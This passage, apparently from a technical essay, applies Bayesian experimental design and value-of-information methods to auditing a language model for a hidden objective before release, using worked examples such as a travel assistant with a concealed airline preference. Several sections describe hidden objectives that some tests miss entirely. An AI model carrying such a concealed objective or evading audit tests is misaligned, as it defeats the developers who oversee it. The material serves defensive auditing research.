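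*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024) argues against designing experiments only to learn a system's parameters. Some uncertainties affect the decision much more than others, and people can often decide well while much uncertainty remains. The paper values an action by its predicted outcomes. A doctor, for instance, may choose a treatment by how the patient is likely to respond, without knowing the whole biological mechanism. In an audit, the prediction is about what the model will do after release. A circuit detail matters to the decision if it would change that prediction, and in the example A's four details would not.

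### How the ranking depends on the losses

The value of 2.05 depends on how much the developer loses by withholding a clean model. If that loss is c and the loss from releasing a model with a hidden objective stays at 100, the release threshold is c / (100 + c).

| Loss c | Threshold | Action without a test | Perfect information | B | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | Withhold | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
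| 5 | 0.048 | Withhold | 4.5 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | Withhold | 9.0 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.167 | Release | 10 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 0.333 | Release | 10 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.500 | Release | 10 | 0 | 4.1 |

Experiment A is worth 0 in every row. B is worth more than A over most of the range, but it is also worth 0 at both ends. When c is 2, even a negative result from B leaves the probability at 0.024, above the threshold, so the developer withholds the model either way. When c is 100, even a positive result raises the probability only to 0.47, below the threshold, so the developer releases the model either way.

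In between, B can change the action, but which result changes it depends on c. If c is below about 11, the developer would withhold the model without a test and release it after a negative result. If c is higher, they would release it without a test and withhold it after a positive result. B is worth the most, about 7, when the two actions look equally good before the test.

The strict test overtakes B when c reaches about 37, because B wrongly flags ten times as many clean models and each of those mistakes now counts heavily. EIG does not depend on c, so it ranks A first, B second and the strict test third in every row.

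A researcher could instead calculate the information gain about the hidden objective alone. This would fix the problem with A by reducing its gain to 0 bits. But the gains for B and the strict test would remain 0.16 and 0.15 bits, so B would still rank slightly higher in the last two rows, where the strict test is worth more. The restricted measure excludes irrelevant detail but does not account for whether a missed objective or a false alarm is the worse mistake.

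Few developers could say whether c is 5 or 8, but often they would not need to, because B is worth more than 2 for any c between 5 and 66. When people cannot agree on the stakes, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value of information across a class of decision problems and looking at the worst case. Here the result would depend on which values of c the class included, because B's worst-case value is zero if c could be as low as 2.

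Sometimes one experiment is at least as good as another whatever the losses are. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, reviews David Blackwell's 1950s condition for this. Someone who has the better experiment's result must be able to simulate the other experiment by adding randomness to that result, without knowing the truth. Suppose a careless assistant replaces one in ten of B's results with a coin toss. Anyone with the original results could do the same, so the assistant's records can never be worth more than B itself. They cannot have a higher EIG either, because DeGroot's version of the result also covers information measures based on entropy.

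Neither B nor the strict test meets the condition relative to the other. B detects more hidden objectives but also produces more false alarms, and adding randomness to either test's results cannot reproduce the other test. Ginebra notes that the choice between two such experiments can depend on the decision problem.

### Information gain as the value of one particular decision

The forecasting problem in the previous section tied EIG to the decision of which probabilities to publish. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) showed more generally that maximising EIG is a special case of maximising expected utility.

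If q stands for the forecaster's published probabilities and M for the true mechanism, her loss is −log₂ q(M). If she gave the true mechanism a probability of 1/8, she loses 3. If she gave it 1/2, she loses 1. She minimises her expected loss by publishing the probabilities she actually holds, and that minimum is the entropy H(M). After an experiment with result y, it is H(M | y). Putting both into the formula for the value of information gives

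VOI(x) = H(M) − E[H(M | y)] = EIG(x)

In the base example, she would have to report on all 2,048 hypotheses, with an expected loss of 10.47 before any experiment. Experiment A would reduce that loss to 6.47, and experiment B would reduce it to 10.31. Full mapping is therefore the right decision rule for someone who must state beliefs about everything in the mechanism and is equally accountable for each belief.

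Bernardo's result also explains why the score has to be a logarithm. An online article with the same title as his paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, goes through the argument, which puts three conditions on the score:

1. **Honesty.** The forecaster must do best, on average, by reporting exactly what she believes, and any other report must do worse.
2. **Locality.** Her score may depend only on the probability she gave to the truth, and not on how she divided the rest among the wrong answers.
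3. **Smoothness.** A small change in her report must not make the score jump.

The only scores that meet all three have the form k log q(M) + g(M), where k is a constant and g can be any function of the true mechanism. The g term cancels because it does not depend on what she reports and an experiment does not change its expected value on average. This leaves k times the EIG, and k does not affect which experiment ranks first.

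Locality is the hardest of these to defend, as the article concedes. Suppose two researchers each gave 1% probability to the true circuit. One spread the remaining 99% over circuits that differ from the true one by a single edge, and the other spread it over circuits that have almost nothing in common with it. They receive the same score, although most people would prefer the first researcher's map. The score also doesn't depend on what a mistake is about. Giving the truth a probability of 0.1 adds 3.3 bits to the loss, whether the question is about a hidden objective or about which head carries the word "Lisbon".

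Other measures of uncertainty correspond to other decisions. DeGroot shows that reducing variance is the right aim for someone who must estimate a number and whose loss is the square of the error. Raising the probability of the most likely hypothesis is right for someone who gets one guess and gains only if it is correct. He adds that every well-behaved measure of uncertainty arises from some decision problem. A mapper who picks experiments by how much they narrow her estimates of edge strength has therefore chosen a set of losses too, even if she hasn't written them down.

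Bernardo's case for EIG starts from the fact that a scientist seldom has "a clear idea of the utility of his results". This is true of much basic research on circuits, where nobody yet knows what a map will be used for. But the developer in the base example knows which two actions are available and roughly how bad each mistake would be.

Setting a price per bit puts the two rules on the same scale. A LessWrong post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, points out that multiplying the logarithmic score by a constant b means paying b for each bit. If the developer would pay b per bit for general knowledge of the model, in addition to what an experiment is worth for the release decision, then A is worth 4b and B is worth 2.05 + 0.16b. A ranks first only if b is above about 0.53. The developer would then be paying more than 2.1 for the four circuit details, nearly half of what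 it would pay to know for certain whether the model has a hidden objective.

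## Procedures for picking the next experiment when a decision is the target

An audit usually takes several experiments, and the best second experiment depends on the result of the first. The auditor therefore needs a procedure that specifies what to supply at the start, how to score each candidate experiment, how to update after a result, and when to stop.

Published procedures differ in how much the auditor must know about the decision. To choose experiments that give information about the target property, he needs only a question about the model. To choose experiments that separate decision regions, he must also know which action is best under each hypothesis. To maximise the expected gain, he must also know the size of every loss.

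### Information about one property

Let z be the target property, written as a function of the mechanism, z = f(M). In the base example z has two values, "hidden objective" and "no hidden objective". The score of an experiment is the information that its result y should give about z:

I(z; y) = H(z) − E[H(z | y)]

This can never exceed the EIG about the whole mechanism. Anyone who knows M also knows z, so learning both is the same as learning M, and the chain rule gives

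I(M; y) = I(z; y) + I(M; y | z)

The last term is how much someone who already knew z would learn about the mechanism from the result. It is an average information gain, so it cannot be negative. All 4 bits from experiment A fall under this term, while all 0.16 bits from B are about z.

The two scores are equal for every experiment if z also determines M, that is, if no two mechanisms share a value of z. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about causal systems, where z can be anything from the effect of one intervention to the complete causal graph. An auditor who keeps adding questions to z will gradually come to choose the same experiments as someone mapping the full mechanism.

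At the start he supplies a prior for z and the probability of each result given z, and after each result he updates with Bayes' rule. B's rates of 80% and 10% are such probabilities, averaged over the mechanisms with and without a hidden objective. He needs to know nothing else about M to score a first test. A second test is harder to score because it runs on the same model. If B misses objectives that are active only in Portuguese, another test in English will probably miss them too. He then has to keep separate probabilities for the mechanisms that affect both tests, and add them up to get the probability of z.

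The score does not provide a stopping rule, since almost any relevant test gives a little information about z. He can stop when the budget runs out, when every remaining test would use too much of the budget per bit, or when the entropy of z falls below some level. But entropy is a poor guide to how much more information could improve the decision. The entropy of z is 1.00 bit after a positive result from B and 0.16 bits after a negative one, yet perfect information would be worth nearly the same in both cases (2.65 and 2.41).

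### Separating the decision regions

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) presents EC², a method that focuses directly on the choice of action. It aims to eliminate at least one hypothesis from every pair that calls for different actions. The paper calls these pairs "edges", but this section uses "pairs" because an edge in a circuit is something else.

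1. **Inputs.** The auditor lists the hypotheses with their probabilities, the tests with their costs, and the result that each hypothesis predicts for each test. He groups the hypotheses by best action.
2. **Pairs.** He pairs each hypothesis with every hypothesis in a different group. A pair's weight is the product of the two probabilities.
3. **Score.** A result removes a pair if it rules out one or both members. A test's score is the weight it should remove on average, divided by its cost.
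4. **Update.** He runs the test with the highest score and deletes every hypothesis that the result contradicts.
5. **Stop.** He stops when no pairs are left, because all the remaining hypotheses then recommend the same action.

Six hypothetical circuits could explain how the travel assistant chooses between two close fares. The company can release the assistant or withhold it. Each test requires the same resources, and the table gives its result under each circuit, where "yes" means the recommendation changes.

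| Circuit | What settles the choice | Prior | Best action | Patch head 12 | Patch head 31 | Swap airline names | Add a bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Fare alone | 0.3 | Release | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C2 | Fare and travel time | 0.2 | Release | Yes | No | No | No |
| C3 | Fare plus bag fees in the listing | 0.2 | Release | No | No | No | Yes |
| C4 | Fare plus bag fees remembered for each airline | 0.1 | Release | No | No | Yes | Yes |
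| C5 | Preference for Northway, in early layers | 0.1 | Withhold | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C6 | Preference for Northway, in late layers | 0.1 | Withhold | No | No | Yes | No |

The release group has a probability of 0.8 and the withhold group 0.2, so the pairs have a total weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If swapping the names makes no difference, C1, C2 and C3 remain and no pairs are left. If it does make a difference, C4, C5 and C6 remain, and the remaining pairs have a total weight of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The second outcome has a probability of 0.3, so the expected weight left is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, and the test removes 0.154 on average.

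| Test | Information about the circuit | Information about the best action | Pair weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch head 12 | 1.00 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.130 |
| Patch head 31 | 0.97 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.118 |
| Swap airline names | 0.88 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.154 |
| Add a bag | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.090 |

A mapper would start by patching head 12, while an auditor using EC² would start by swapping the names. In 70% of cases the auditor would see no change and could recommend release at once. Otherwise he would add a bag, which separates C4 from the two circuits that favour Northway. He would need 1.3 tests on average, and no other order needs fewer. He would not test whether a preference for Northway sits in early or late layers, because the company would withhold the assistant either way.

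The mapper needs 2.5 tests on average to identify the circuit. If she kept her order but stopped as soon as the best action was clear, she would need 1.5. In this example, most of the saving comes from stopping earlier, and the better order adds only a little.

The pair score also differs from the information a test gives about the best action. Patching head 31 gives almost none of that information, but it removes more pair weight than adding a bag does, because either result rules out at least one circuit in each group. The difference matters when a test is useful mainly for what it lets later tests show.

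### The guarantee and its repair

Golovin and colleagues state that the expected cost of EC² is at most

2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the expected cost of the best possible procedure, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. With six circuits and a p_min of 0.1, the factor is 5.6. The argument relies on diminishing returns: the weight that a given test should remove never rises as other results come in.

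The general theorem behind this bound had a flawed proof, which Nan and Saligrama pointed out in 2017. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a weaker version, in which the factor is

4(1 + ln(Q/η))

Here Q is the total weight to remove and η is the smallest nonzero weight that can remain. In the example Q is 0.16 and η is 0.01, which gives a factor of about 15. In *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Harris and Nagarajan (2024) later showed that the original theorem is false in general. They built a small problem in which the theorem implies that the greedy choice is optimal, but the actual ratio of greedy to optimal is 1.15, and a computer search found a case with a ratio of 1.3. Their problem does not involve pairs of hypotheses, so EC² might still satisfy the original bound, but the original proof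 no longer supports it.

A guarantee within a factor of 15 is useless for a list of four tests, but such guarantees matter more when the list is long. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the corrected factor is at most about 115. Full mapping can do far worse. Suppose each hypothesis is a different circuit, only one circuit is harmful, and each test checks for one circuit. An auditor would check for the harmful circuit and finish after one test. Someone mapping the full mechanism has no reason to start with that test, because every test gives her the same amount of information. Golovin and colleagues show that she may need half a million tests on average.

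### Errors in tests and overlapping actions

The six-circuit example assumes that each circuit determines the result of every test. Real tests make errors, so a single result seldom rules out a hypothesis completely. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some pairs can then survive every available test, in which case the auditor would never reach the stopping point.

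Golovin and colleagues define each hypothesis as a complete list of results, one for every available test. The auditor groups these lists by the action that would be best given all the results in each list, and stops when the remaining tests could no longer change the action. This allows for errors that several tests share, but the number of lists grows quickly, and twenty yes-or-no tests produce about a million. The method also guarantees only that the auditor reaches the same decision as he would after running every test, so he will still miss any kind of objective that all the available tests miss.

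Sometimes more than one action is acceptable under the same hypothesis. Suppose the company could also hide airline names from the assistant. This would remove the preference for Northway in C5 and C6 and do no harm in C1, C2 and C3, but it would break C4, which needs the names to look up bag fees. The auditor could then choose between the actions with one test, adding a bag. If the recommendation changes, the circuit is C3 or C4 and the company can release the assistant as it is. Otherwise, the company can hide the names without knowing whether the assistant had a preference.

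Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, extend the pair method to overlapping regions like these. In one application, a robot hand needs to locate a button only closely enough to press it. An auditor who checked only pairs would stop too early, because any two of three hypotheses may share an acceptable action while no action suits all three. Javdani and colleagues therefore use larger sets of hypotheses, whose size k depends on how much the regions overlap, and remove every set that no single action covers. They stop when one action is acceptable under every remaining hypothesis. Their stated cost factor, k ln(1/p_min) + 1, relies on the same flawed theorem.

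Both methods use the losses only to decide which actions are best or acceptable. Even if releasing a biased assistant is 20 times as bad as withholding a sound one, that does not increase the weight of any pair. The auditor also doesn't consider whether the next test is worth running. These methods suit a company that has already decided to test until the answer is clear and wants to reach that answer with little testing.

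### Maximising the gain with a trained policy

Huang and colleagues score each experiment by its value of information, so B again scores 2.05 in the base example. They call this score expected decision utility gain and write it with utilities instead of losses.

Calculating this for every candidate after every result takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues train a neural network to choose the experiments. The user supplies a way to simulate experiments and their outcomes, a set of actions, a utility function and a fixed number of experiments, T. The network has two outputs. One predicts the results of experiments not yet run, which the user needs to compare actions. The other gives each candidate experiment a probability of being chosen next.

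The network trains on many simulated series of experiments. After each experiment, it receives a reward equal to the change in the expected utility of the best action. DeGroot rejected this before-and-after comparison as a measure of a single result, but its average over possible results is correct, and training maximises an average. An experiment also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so the network can learn to choose an experiment that gains nothing by itself but makes a later one useful. Rewards count for less the later they come. If they all counted fully, the intermediate values would cancel, and the total would be the expected utility at the end minus the expected utility at the start.

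Once the network is trained, the auditor feeds in the experiments so far and their results, and the network returns the next experiment in a single pass, without a separate Bayesian update. The auditor stops after T experiments whatever the results, so an early, decisive answer doesn't reduce the number of tests unless the auditor adds a stopping rule.

In one test of the method, the network queried simulated records of earlier patients and then chose among four treatments for a new patient. Over 100 new patients, it chose correctly more often than five other methods, including one designed to reduce uncertainty about the best decision. In another test, it had to find the three best settings for a machine-learning model, and its lead was clearest in the first ten queries.

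Neither task resembles an audit of a language model, where the main difficulty would be making the simulator realistic. An auditor can easily simulate tests by assuming their rates of detection and false alarms, but the network would then be only as good as those assumptions. Training the network on real models would require many models with known objectives, and the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues released are few for this purpose. Huang and colleagues warn that performance could suffer if the simulated model is wrong or the utility function changes after training. They add that training can be unstable when rewards are rare, as they would be in an audit where most results wouldn't change the best action.

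### Where a one-step rule fails

A one-step rule scores each experiment as if it were the last before the decision. In the base example, an auditor who has B on his list would start with it and do well. Suppose instead that he has only weak tests, each positive for 50% of models with a hidden objective and 30% of models without one. Suppose also that the tests' errors are independent given whether the model has a hidden objective.

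| Number of weak tests | Probability of a hidden objective if all are negative | Value of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.80 |

The release threshold is 0.048. Running only one or two tests has no value, because the probability stays above the threshold even if the results are all negative, and the developer withholds the model either way. Three negative results bring the probability below the threshold. This happens 32% of the time, and releasing the model then has an expected loss of 3.89, compared with 4.81 for withholding it. Multiplying the saving of 0.91 by 0.32 gives the three tests a value of 0.29.

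An auditor who uses the one-step rule gives every weak test a value of 0. If the tests use any resources, he runs none of them, even though the first would give him 0.011 bits of information about the hidden objective.

The loss from stopping can be much larger than 0.29. The strict test from the previous section, which detects half of hidden objectives and has a 1% false-alarm rate, is also worth 0 on its own, but two such tests with independent errors are worth 1.91, nearly as much as B. If the second test misses every objective that the first one missed, the pair is worth 0 again, because two negative results still leave the probability of a hidden objective at 0.054.

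Golovin and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations. They wanted to identify, with as few questions as possible, which of four economic theories best described how a person chooses between gambles. When answers contained errors, choosing questions by their one-step value of information worked significantly worse than choosing them at random. Choosing by information gain worked better than random, and a fast approximation to EC² did better still. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation.

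### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the general pattern in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates their theorem that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If a larger amount is worth something, then over some range each further unit must be worth more than the one before. As a result, nobody buys information in small quantities.

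The theorem assumes, roughly, that information increases smoothly from nothing and that the best action responds smoothly to it. The developer's problem is simpler because there are only two actions. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that when there are finitely many actions and the prior lies inside the region where one action is best, information that hardly moves the prior is worthless.

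Improving a single weak test has the same effect as adding tests. If the false-alarm rate stays at 30% and the detection rate rises from 50%, the test has no value until it detects about 68.5% of hidden objectives. Each further percentage point adds 0.10, up to 3.15 for a test that misses none. A team that raised detection from 50% to 65% would have gained nothing for this decision, unless it planned to improve the test further or combine it with others.

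Whitmeyer's main result shows that whether the value of information starts with a flat stretch depends on which experiments are available. He measures the quantity of information by, for example, the expected fall in entropy, and assumes that the decision-maker can pick the most useful experiment for any given quantity. The flat stretch then disappears, so even a tiny amount of information is worth something.

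For example, suppose a test could prove that a model is clean, but only for 1% of clean models, and gave the auditor almost no information about the rest. It would provide about 0.0014 bits, an eighth of what a weak test provides. But because the developer could release the models it cleared, the test would be worth 0.90 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.045, while the weak test is worth 0. When the default is to withhold, a small chance of clearing the model can be worth more than a guaranteed small shift in the probability that it is clean. Current tests probably cannot clear a language model of hidden objectives with that much confidence.

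### Looking further ahead

The direct remedy is to plan several steps ahead. Let V_n(p) be the lowest expected loss, including the cost of testing, when the probability of a hidden objective is p and up to n weak tests remain. If each test costs c, then

V_n(p) = min{ 100p, 5(1 − p), c + E[V_{n−1}(p′)] }

The three terms stand for releasing the model now, withholding it now, and running another test, after which the probability becomes p′. When no tests are left, only the first two terms apply, and the auditor works backwards from that case.

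Suppose he can run at most three weak tests and each costs 0.10. Running all three as a batch costs 0.30, slightly more than the 0.29 they are worth. If he runs them one at a time, he can stop at the first positive result, because no results from the remaining tests could then justify release. He runs 2.15 tests on average, which costs 0.21, so testing is worthwhile.

The calculation grows quickly when the tests differ. A set of 100 yes-or-no experiments allows about 7.8 million possible sequences of three experiments and their results, and more than 10²² sequences of ten. This is why Huang and colleagues train a policy in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also train a policy over whole sequences, but reward it for information about z.

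Valuing tests in batches is simpler. The auditor treats a set of tests as one experiment and applies the ordinary formula. A computer can check all 161,700 ways to choose three tests from 100 if the outcome probabilities are easy to calculate. A batch of three is still too small for some problems, and value can rise unevenly as tests are added. In the table, the fifth weak test adds about 0.05 and the sixth adds 0.30.

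When every test has a one-step value of 0, an auditor can also choose tests by how much information they give about z. Each weak test has a positive score on this measure, so he would at least begin. He should still check whether the whole series is worth the effort, because the score would be positive even if he could run only two tests.

Separating decision regions also lets him choose a first test. Three weak tests have eight possible combinations of results, and only the combination of three negatives leads to release. The first test removes 64% of the pair weight on average, because a positive result settles the action at once.

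Golovin and colleagues construct a case where choosing tests by information about z also fails. In a version with 1,024 possible answers, the mechanism has two variants for each answer. One test reveals the variant, and ten others each reveal one binary digit of the answer, but only to someone who knows the variant. Together, these eleven tests always identify the answer, but no single one changes the probability of any answer if run first, so each initially scores 0 on both information about z and one-step value. An auditor using either score would instead check the possible answers one at a time, which takes more than 500 tests on average. EC² avoids this failure because learning the variant rules out half the hypotheses, and with them many of the pairs, even though every answer remains as likely as before.

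## How many experiments a decision saves over a full map

In the six-circuit example, the auditor needed 1.3 tests on average and the mapper needed 2.5. A real network has far more detail for an auditor to skip, so he might save many more tests there, depending on how the danger arises inside the network and how much he has to learn before he can target his tests.

### Counting bits

By the earlier estimate, mapping one small circuit in GPT-2 small takes at least 697 yes-or-no experiments on average. An audit's pass-or-fail answer holds at most 1 bit, so its lower limit is about one experiment. The ratio of these lower limits, about 700, is not a reliable estimate of how many experiments an audit saves, because an audit can need far more than one.

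Suppose a danger depends on ten edges. Each edge has an even chance of existing, and a test shows without error whether one edge exists. Mapping all ten edges takes ten tests, but an auditor can stop as soon as he knows whether the danger is present.

| The danger is present if | Uncertainty about the danger | Tests needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| One particular edge exists | 1.00 bit | 1.0 |
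| All ten edges exist | 0.01 bits | 2.0 |
| At least five edges exist | 0.96 bits | 8.3 |
| An odd number of edges exist | 1.00 bit | 10.0 |

The second row could describe a single path from a trigger to a harmful output, where the path fails if any link is missing. In the last row, each edge might reverse the sign of a signal, so that the output is harmful only after an odd number of reversals. The first and last rows start with the same uncertainty, but the last needs ten times as many tests. After nine results, the auditor still puts the probability of danger at 50%, so he saves nothing over mapping all ten edges. Choosing each test by its immediate information about the danger would not help, because every test scores 0 until only one edge is left.

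A correct map of the ten edges always shows whether the danger is present, so the best plan for the decision never takes more tests than the best plan for the map. In a network with 32,000 edges, even the auditor in the last row can skip the other 31,990 if he knows which ten matter. If he doesn't, he needs about 128 bits of information to identify all ten, compared with about 15 to identify a single dangerous edge.

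The number of experiments saved also depends on which experiments are available. If the auditor has a prompt that triggers the harmful output, he may see the combined effect of all ten edges in one run, though he learns nothing about any single edge.

### Repeating a noisy test

Suppose the model in the base example is clean and the auditor keeps repeating test B, which is positive for 80% of models with a hidden objective and 10% of clean ones. A negative result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 0.2/0.9, and a positive result multiplies them by 0.8/0.1. Natural logarithms turn these multiplications into sums, in units called nats. On a clean model, each test adds on average

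0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats

of evidence that the model is clean. Moving the odds of a hidden objective from 1:9 (the 10% prior) to 1:1000 takes ln(1000/9) ≈ 4.71 nats, or about four repeats.

This way of counting comes from Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests in the 1940s. It slightly understates the number of repeats needed, because the auditor can't run a fraction of a test. Three negative results in a row bring the odds to 1:820, just short of the target, and a fourth brings them to about 1:3,700. Allowing for this and for occasional false alarms, he needs about five repeats on average.

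Odds of 1:1000 would suit a developer who considers releasing a model with a hidden objective 1,000 times as bad as withholding a clean one. In the base example, the ratio is 20 and one negative result is enough. Each further tenfold increase in the ratio requires only about two more repeats of the experiment.

Noise increases the number of experiments needed for mapping as well. If each patch on the travel assistant's 90 connections gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, a patch yields 1.76 nats of evidence on average. To be 99.9% sure that the whole map is right, the mapper needs the odds of an error on each connection to be about 1:90,000. That takes about 6.5 patches per connection, or about 580 in total. About 350 would be enough if she accepted a 9% chance of at least one mistake.

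In 1959, Herman Chernoff extended Wald's approach to experimenters who also choose which test to run next. His rule is to treat the currently most likely hypothesis as true and run the test expected to produce the most evidence against its rival. Suppose the auditor can run either B or the strict test, which detects 50% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. While he believes the model is clean, he should run B, which yields 1.15 nats of evidence per test on a clean model, compared with 0.64 for the strict test. Once positive results have made a hidden objective more likely than a clean model, he should switch to the strict test, which yields 1.61 nats per test on a model with a hidden objective, compared with 1.36 for B.

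All these figures assume repeats make independent errors. Repeats on the same model usually don't, so the auditor needs more of them than the figures indicate, and sometimes no number is enough. Suppose one in twenty hidden objectives never affects B, so that B gives the same results on those models as on clean ones. Such models have a prior probability of 0.5%, compared with 90% for clean models. However often the auditor repeats B, he cannot expect to get the odds of a hidden objective below about 1:180. He needs a different kind of test to reach 1:1000.

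### Checking a property without learning the whole

Researchers in property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, study how much less data it takes to check one property of an object than to learn the whole object. A standard result is that checking whether a distribution over n possible outcomes is uniform takes on the order of √n samples, while learning the distribution takes on the order of n.

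Suppose a model is meant to generate random six-digit codes, and an auditor wants to know whether it uses all 1,000,000 codes equally or only a secret half of them. He draws 5,000 codes, which form about 12.5 million pairs, and counts the pairs that match. If the model uses every code, each pair matches with a probability of one in a million, so he expects about 12 or 13 matches. If it uses only half, he expects 25. He can usually tell these cases apart, although he has seen at most 1% of the codes in the secret half. To list most of that half, he would need on the order of a million draws.

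Even a yes-or-no answer takes thousands of samples. That is a few hundred times fewer than a full map needs, and the saving grows with the size of the problem. It also depends on ignoring small departures, so a model that avoided only 100 of the million codes would almost certainly pass.

### Fewer interventions for a smaller part of the graph

The best experimental evidence comes from causal learning, where researchers draw a system as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In an intervention, the experimenter sets one variable, much as a patch sets one activation, and records what happens to the others. Without interventions, the data may show that two variables are connected but not which one affects the other.

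*Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) reports simulations in which the goal was to find the directions of only the arrows within one step of a randomly chosen variable, or within three steps in a second test. An algorithm that searched only the relevant part of the graph consistently used fewer interventions than algorithms that worked out the whole graph.

The paper also calculates the smallest number of interventions that could confirm the directions of a given set of arrows. This number rises as the set grows, up to the number for the full graph.

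Some questions about the graph do not correspond to any particular set of arrows. *ABCD-Strategy* (Agrawal, Squires and colleagues, 2019) chooses the interventions expected to give the most information about any stated function of the graph, such as whether one gene is downstream of another. Even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, so the method scores interventions on a sample of plausible graphs rather than all of them.

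Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under the ideal version of their score, the probability of the true answer tends to 1 as the rounds and samples increase, provided that interventions on single variables can settle the question at all. An earlier score, based on the number of arrows an intervention is expected to orient, can keep selecting the same interventions and never settle the question. The experiments by Agrawal and colleagues show considerable gains over choosing interventions at random, but not how much a targeted question saves over a well-designed search for the whole graph.

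### The same number of experiments, aimed at one query

Zhang and colleagues make that comparison with their goal-oriented method, GO-CBED. Their simplest example has six variables, and the experimenter knows the graph but not the strengths of its connections. The experimenter wants to predict variables 5 and 6 if someone sets variable 3 to 10. Because the relationships are linear, an error of 0.1 in the strength of the connection from 3 to 5 shifts the prediction for variable 5 by 1. Errors in the other strengths can matter much less.

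The best variables to intervene on are 1 and 2 for learning all the strengths, but 3 and 2 for answering the query. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy for each aim, with each policy choosing ten interventions. The policy trained to learn the strengths gained more information about them but did substantially worse on the query than the policy trained for the query.

They then moved to networks of ten variables with nonlinear relationships, where the experimenter does not know the graph either. They compared a policy trained to answer a query with one trained to learn the graph and with random choice. On randomly generated networks, the query policy gained the most information about the query, and its predictions were closest to the true answers.

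The researchers also simulated gene networks based on real ones in *E. coli* and yeast. In the main *E. coli* test, the three approaches performed about equally at first, and the query policy pulled ahead after the third of ten stages. An auditor who compared the two rules after two or three experiments might therefore see no difference.

The gap was smaller for another *E. coli* query, about the effect of variable 5 on variables 7 and 9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that variable 5 is highly informative about both the graph and the query, so both aims lead to similar interventions. Random choice also did well. The gap could also be small in an audit if the components behind a hidden objective were central to the whole circuit.

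There is some doubt about the information measurements in the larger networks, because they estimated the information with a second neural network trained together with each policy. A policy might therefore score well partly because that network can easily interpret its results, and they cannot rule this out entirely. The six-variable example is less open to this objection because its probabilities have exact formulas. In all these tests the policies had equal numbers of interventions, so the results show how much better the answers were but not how many interventions the other policies would have needed to do as well.

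### When to take a single measurement

The query in GO-CBED is still about the system and has no losses attached. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, instead choose an experiment by the loss from the decision that follows it. They study two problems in which the experimenter chooses when to take a single measurement.

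In the first problem, health officials count infections on one day of an epidemic. They then choose quarantine rates for people with and without symptoms that should control the epidemic with 90% probability at the lowest economic cost. In the second, a doctor takes one blood sample and then chooses the lowest dose of a drug that is effective and unlikely to push the drug's peak concentration too high.

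| Measurement | Most information about the parameters | Low expected cost of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Infection count | Day 5 | About days 7 to 11 |
| Blood sample | Hour 17 | About hours 15 to 23, generally lowest near 22 to 23 |

In the epidemic problem, maximising information means counting infections too early for the quarantine decision. In the drug problem, it means measuring at hour 17, which falls within the range of good times, so the doctor loses little. Go and colleagues also report that measuring at hours 22 to 23 gives about as much information as measuring at hour 17. Choosing for information and choosing for the decision can therefore lead to different experiments even when either would do almost equally well.

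In some of the epidemic simulations, no quarantine rate satisfied the constraint, so the researchers filled in the average cost of the simulations that had a solution. This could make a measurement that often leaves officials without a workable plan look better than it is.

Go and colleagues also prove a theorem about uncertainty that is irrelevant to the decision. Let θ be the unknown parameters and J* the cost of the best decision after the measurement. Suppose that the decision's constraints depend on θ only through certain directions. The matrix P* keeps those directions, and I − P* keeps the rest. Then

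(∂J*/∂θ)(I − P*) = 0

Small changes in the irrelevant directions do not affect the cost. An experiment that only reduces uncertainty in those directions can have a high EIG without helping with the decision. Experiment A in the base example is an extreme case, with 4 bits of information and a value of 0.

One example of the theorem is a sensor that has to locate a source on a flat surface, when only the source's vertical position matters. Expected information gain (EIG) peaks sharply at the centre of the surface, but the error in the vertical position is low along a broad horizontal band, so there are many good places to put the sensor.

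The proof covers only cases where the relevant directions are the same for every value of θ, and it describes small changes near a given design. In a language model, the relevant directions may change from one prompt to another, and backup heads can make a component irrelevant until something else fails. The proof also does not rule out benefits from measuring an irrelevant quantity, since if that quantity is correlated with a relevant one, measuring it reduces uncertainty about both.

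### Better experiments or better use of the results

A decision-focused researcher can save experiments by choosing better ones, or by judging the results according to the decision. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. In the problems it covers, a model predicts costs and the decision-maker picks the cheapest option.

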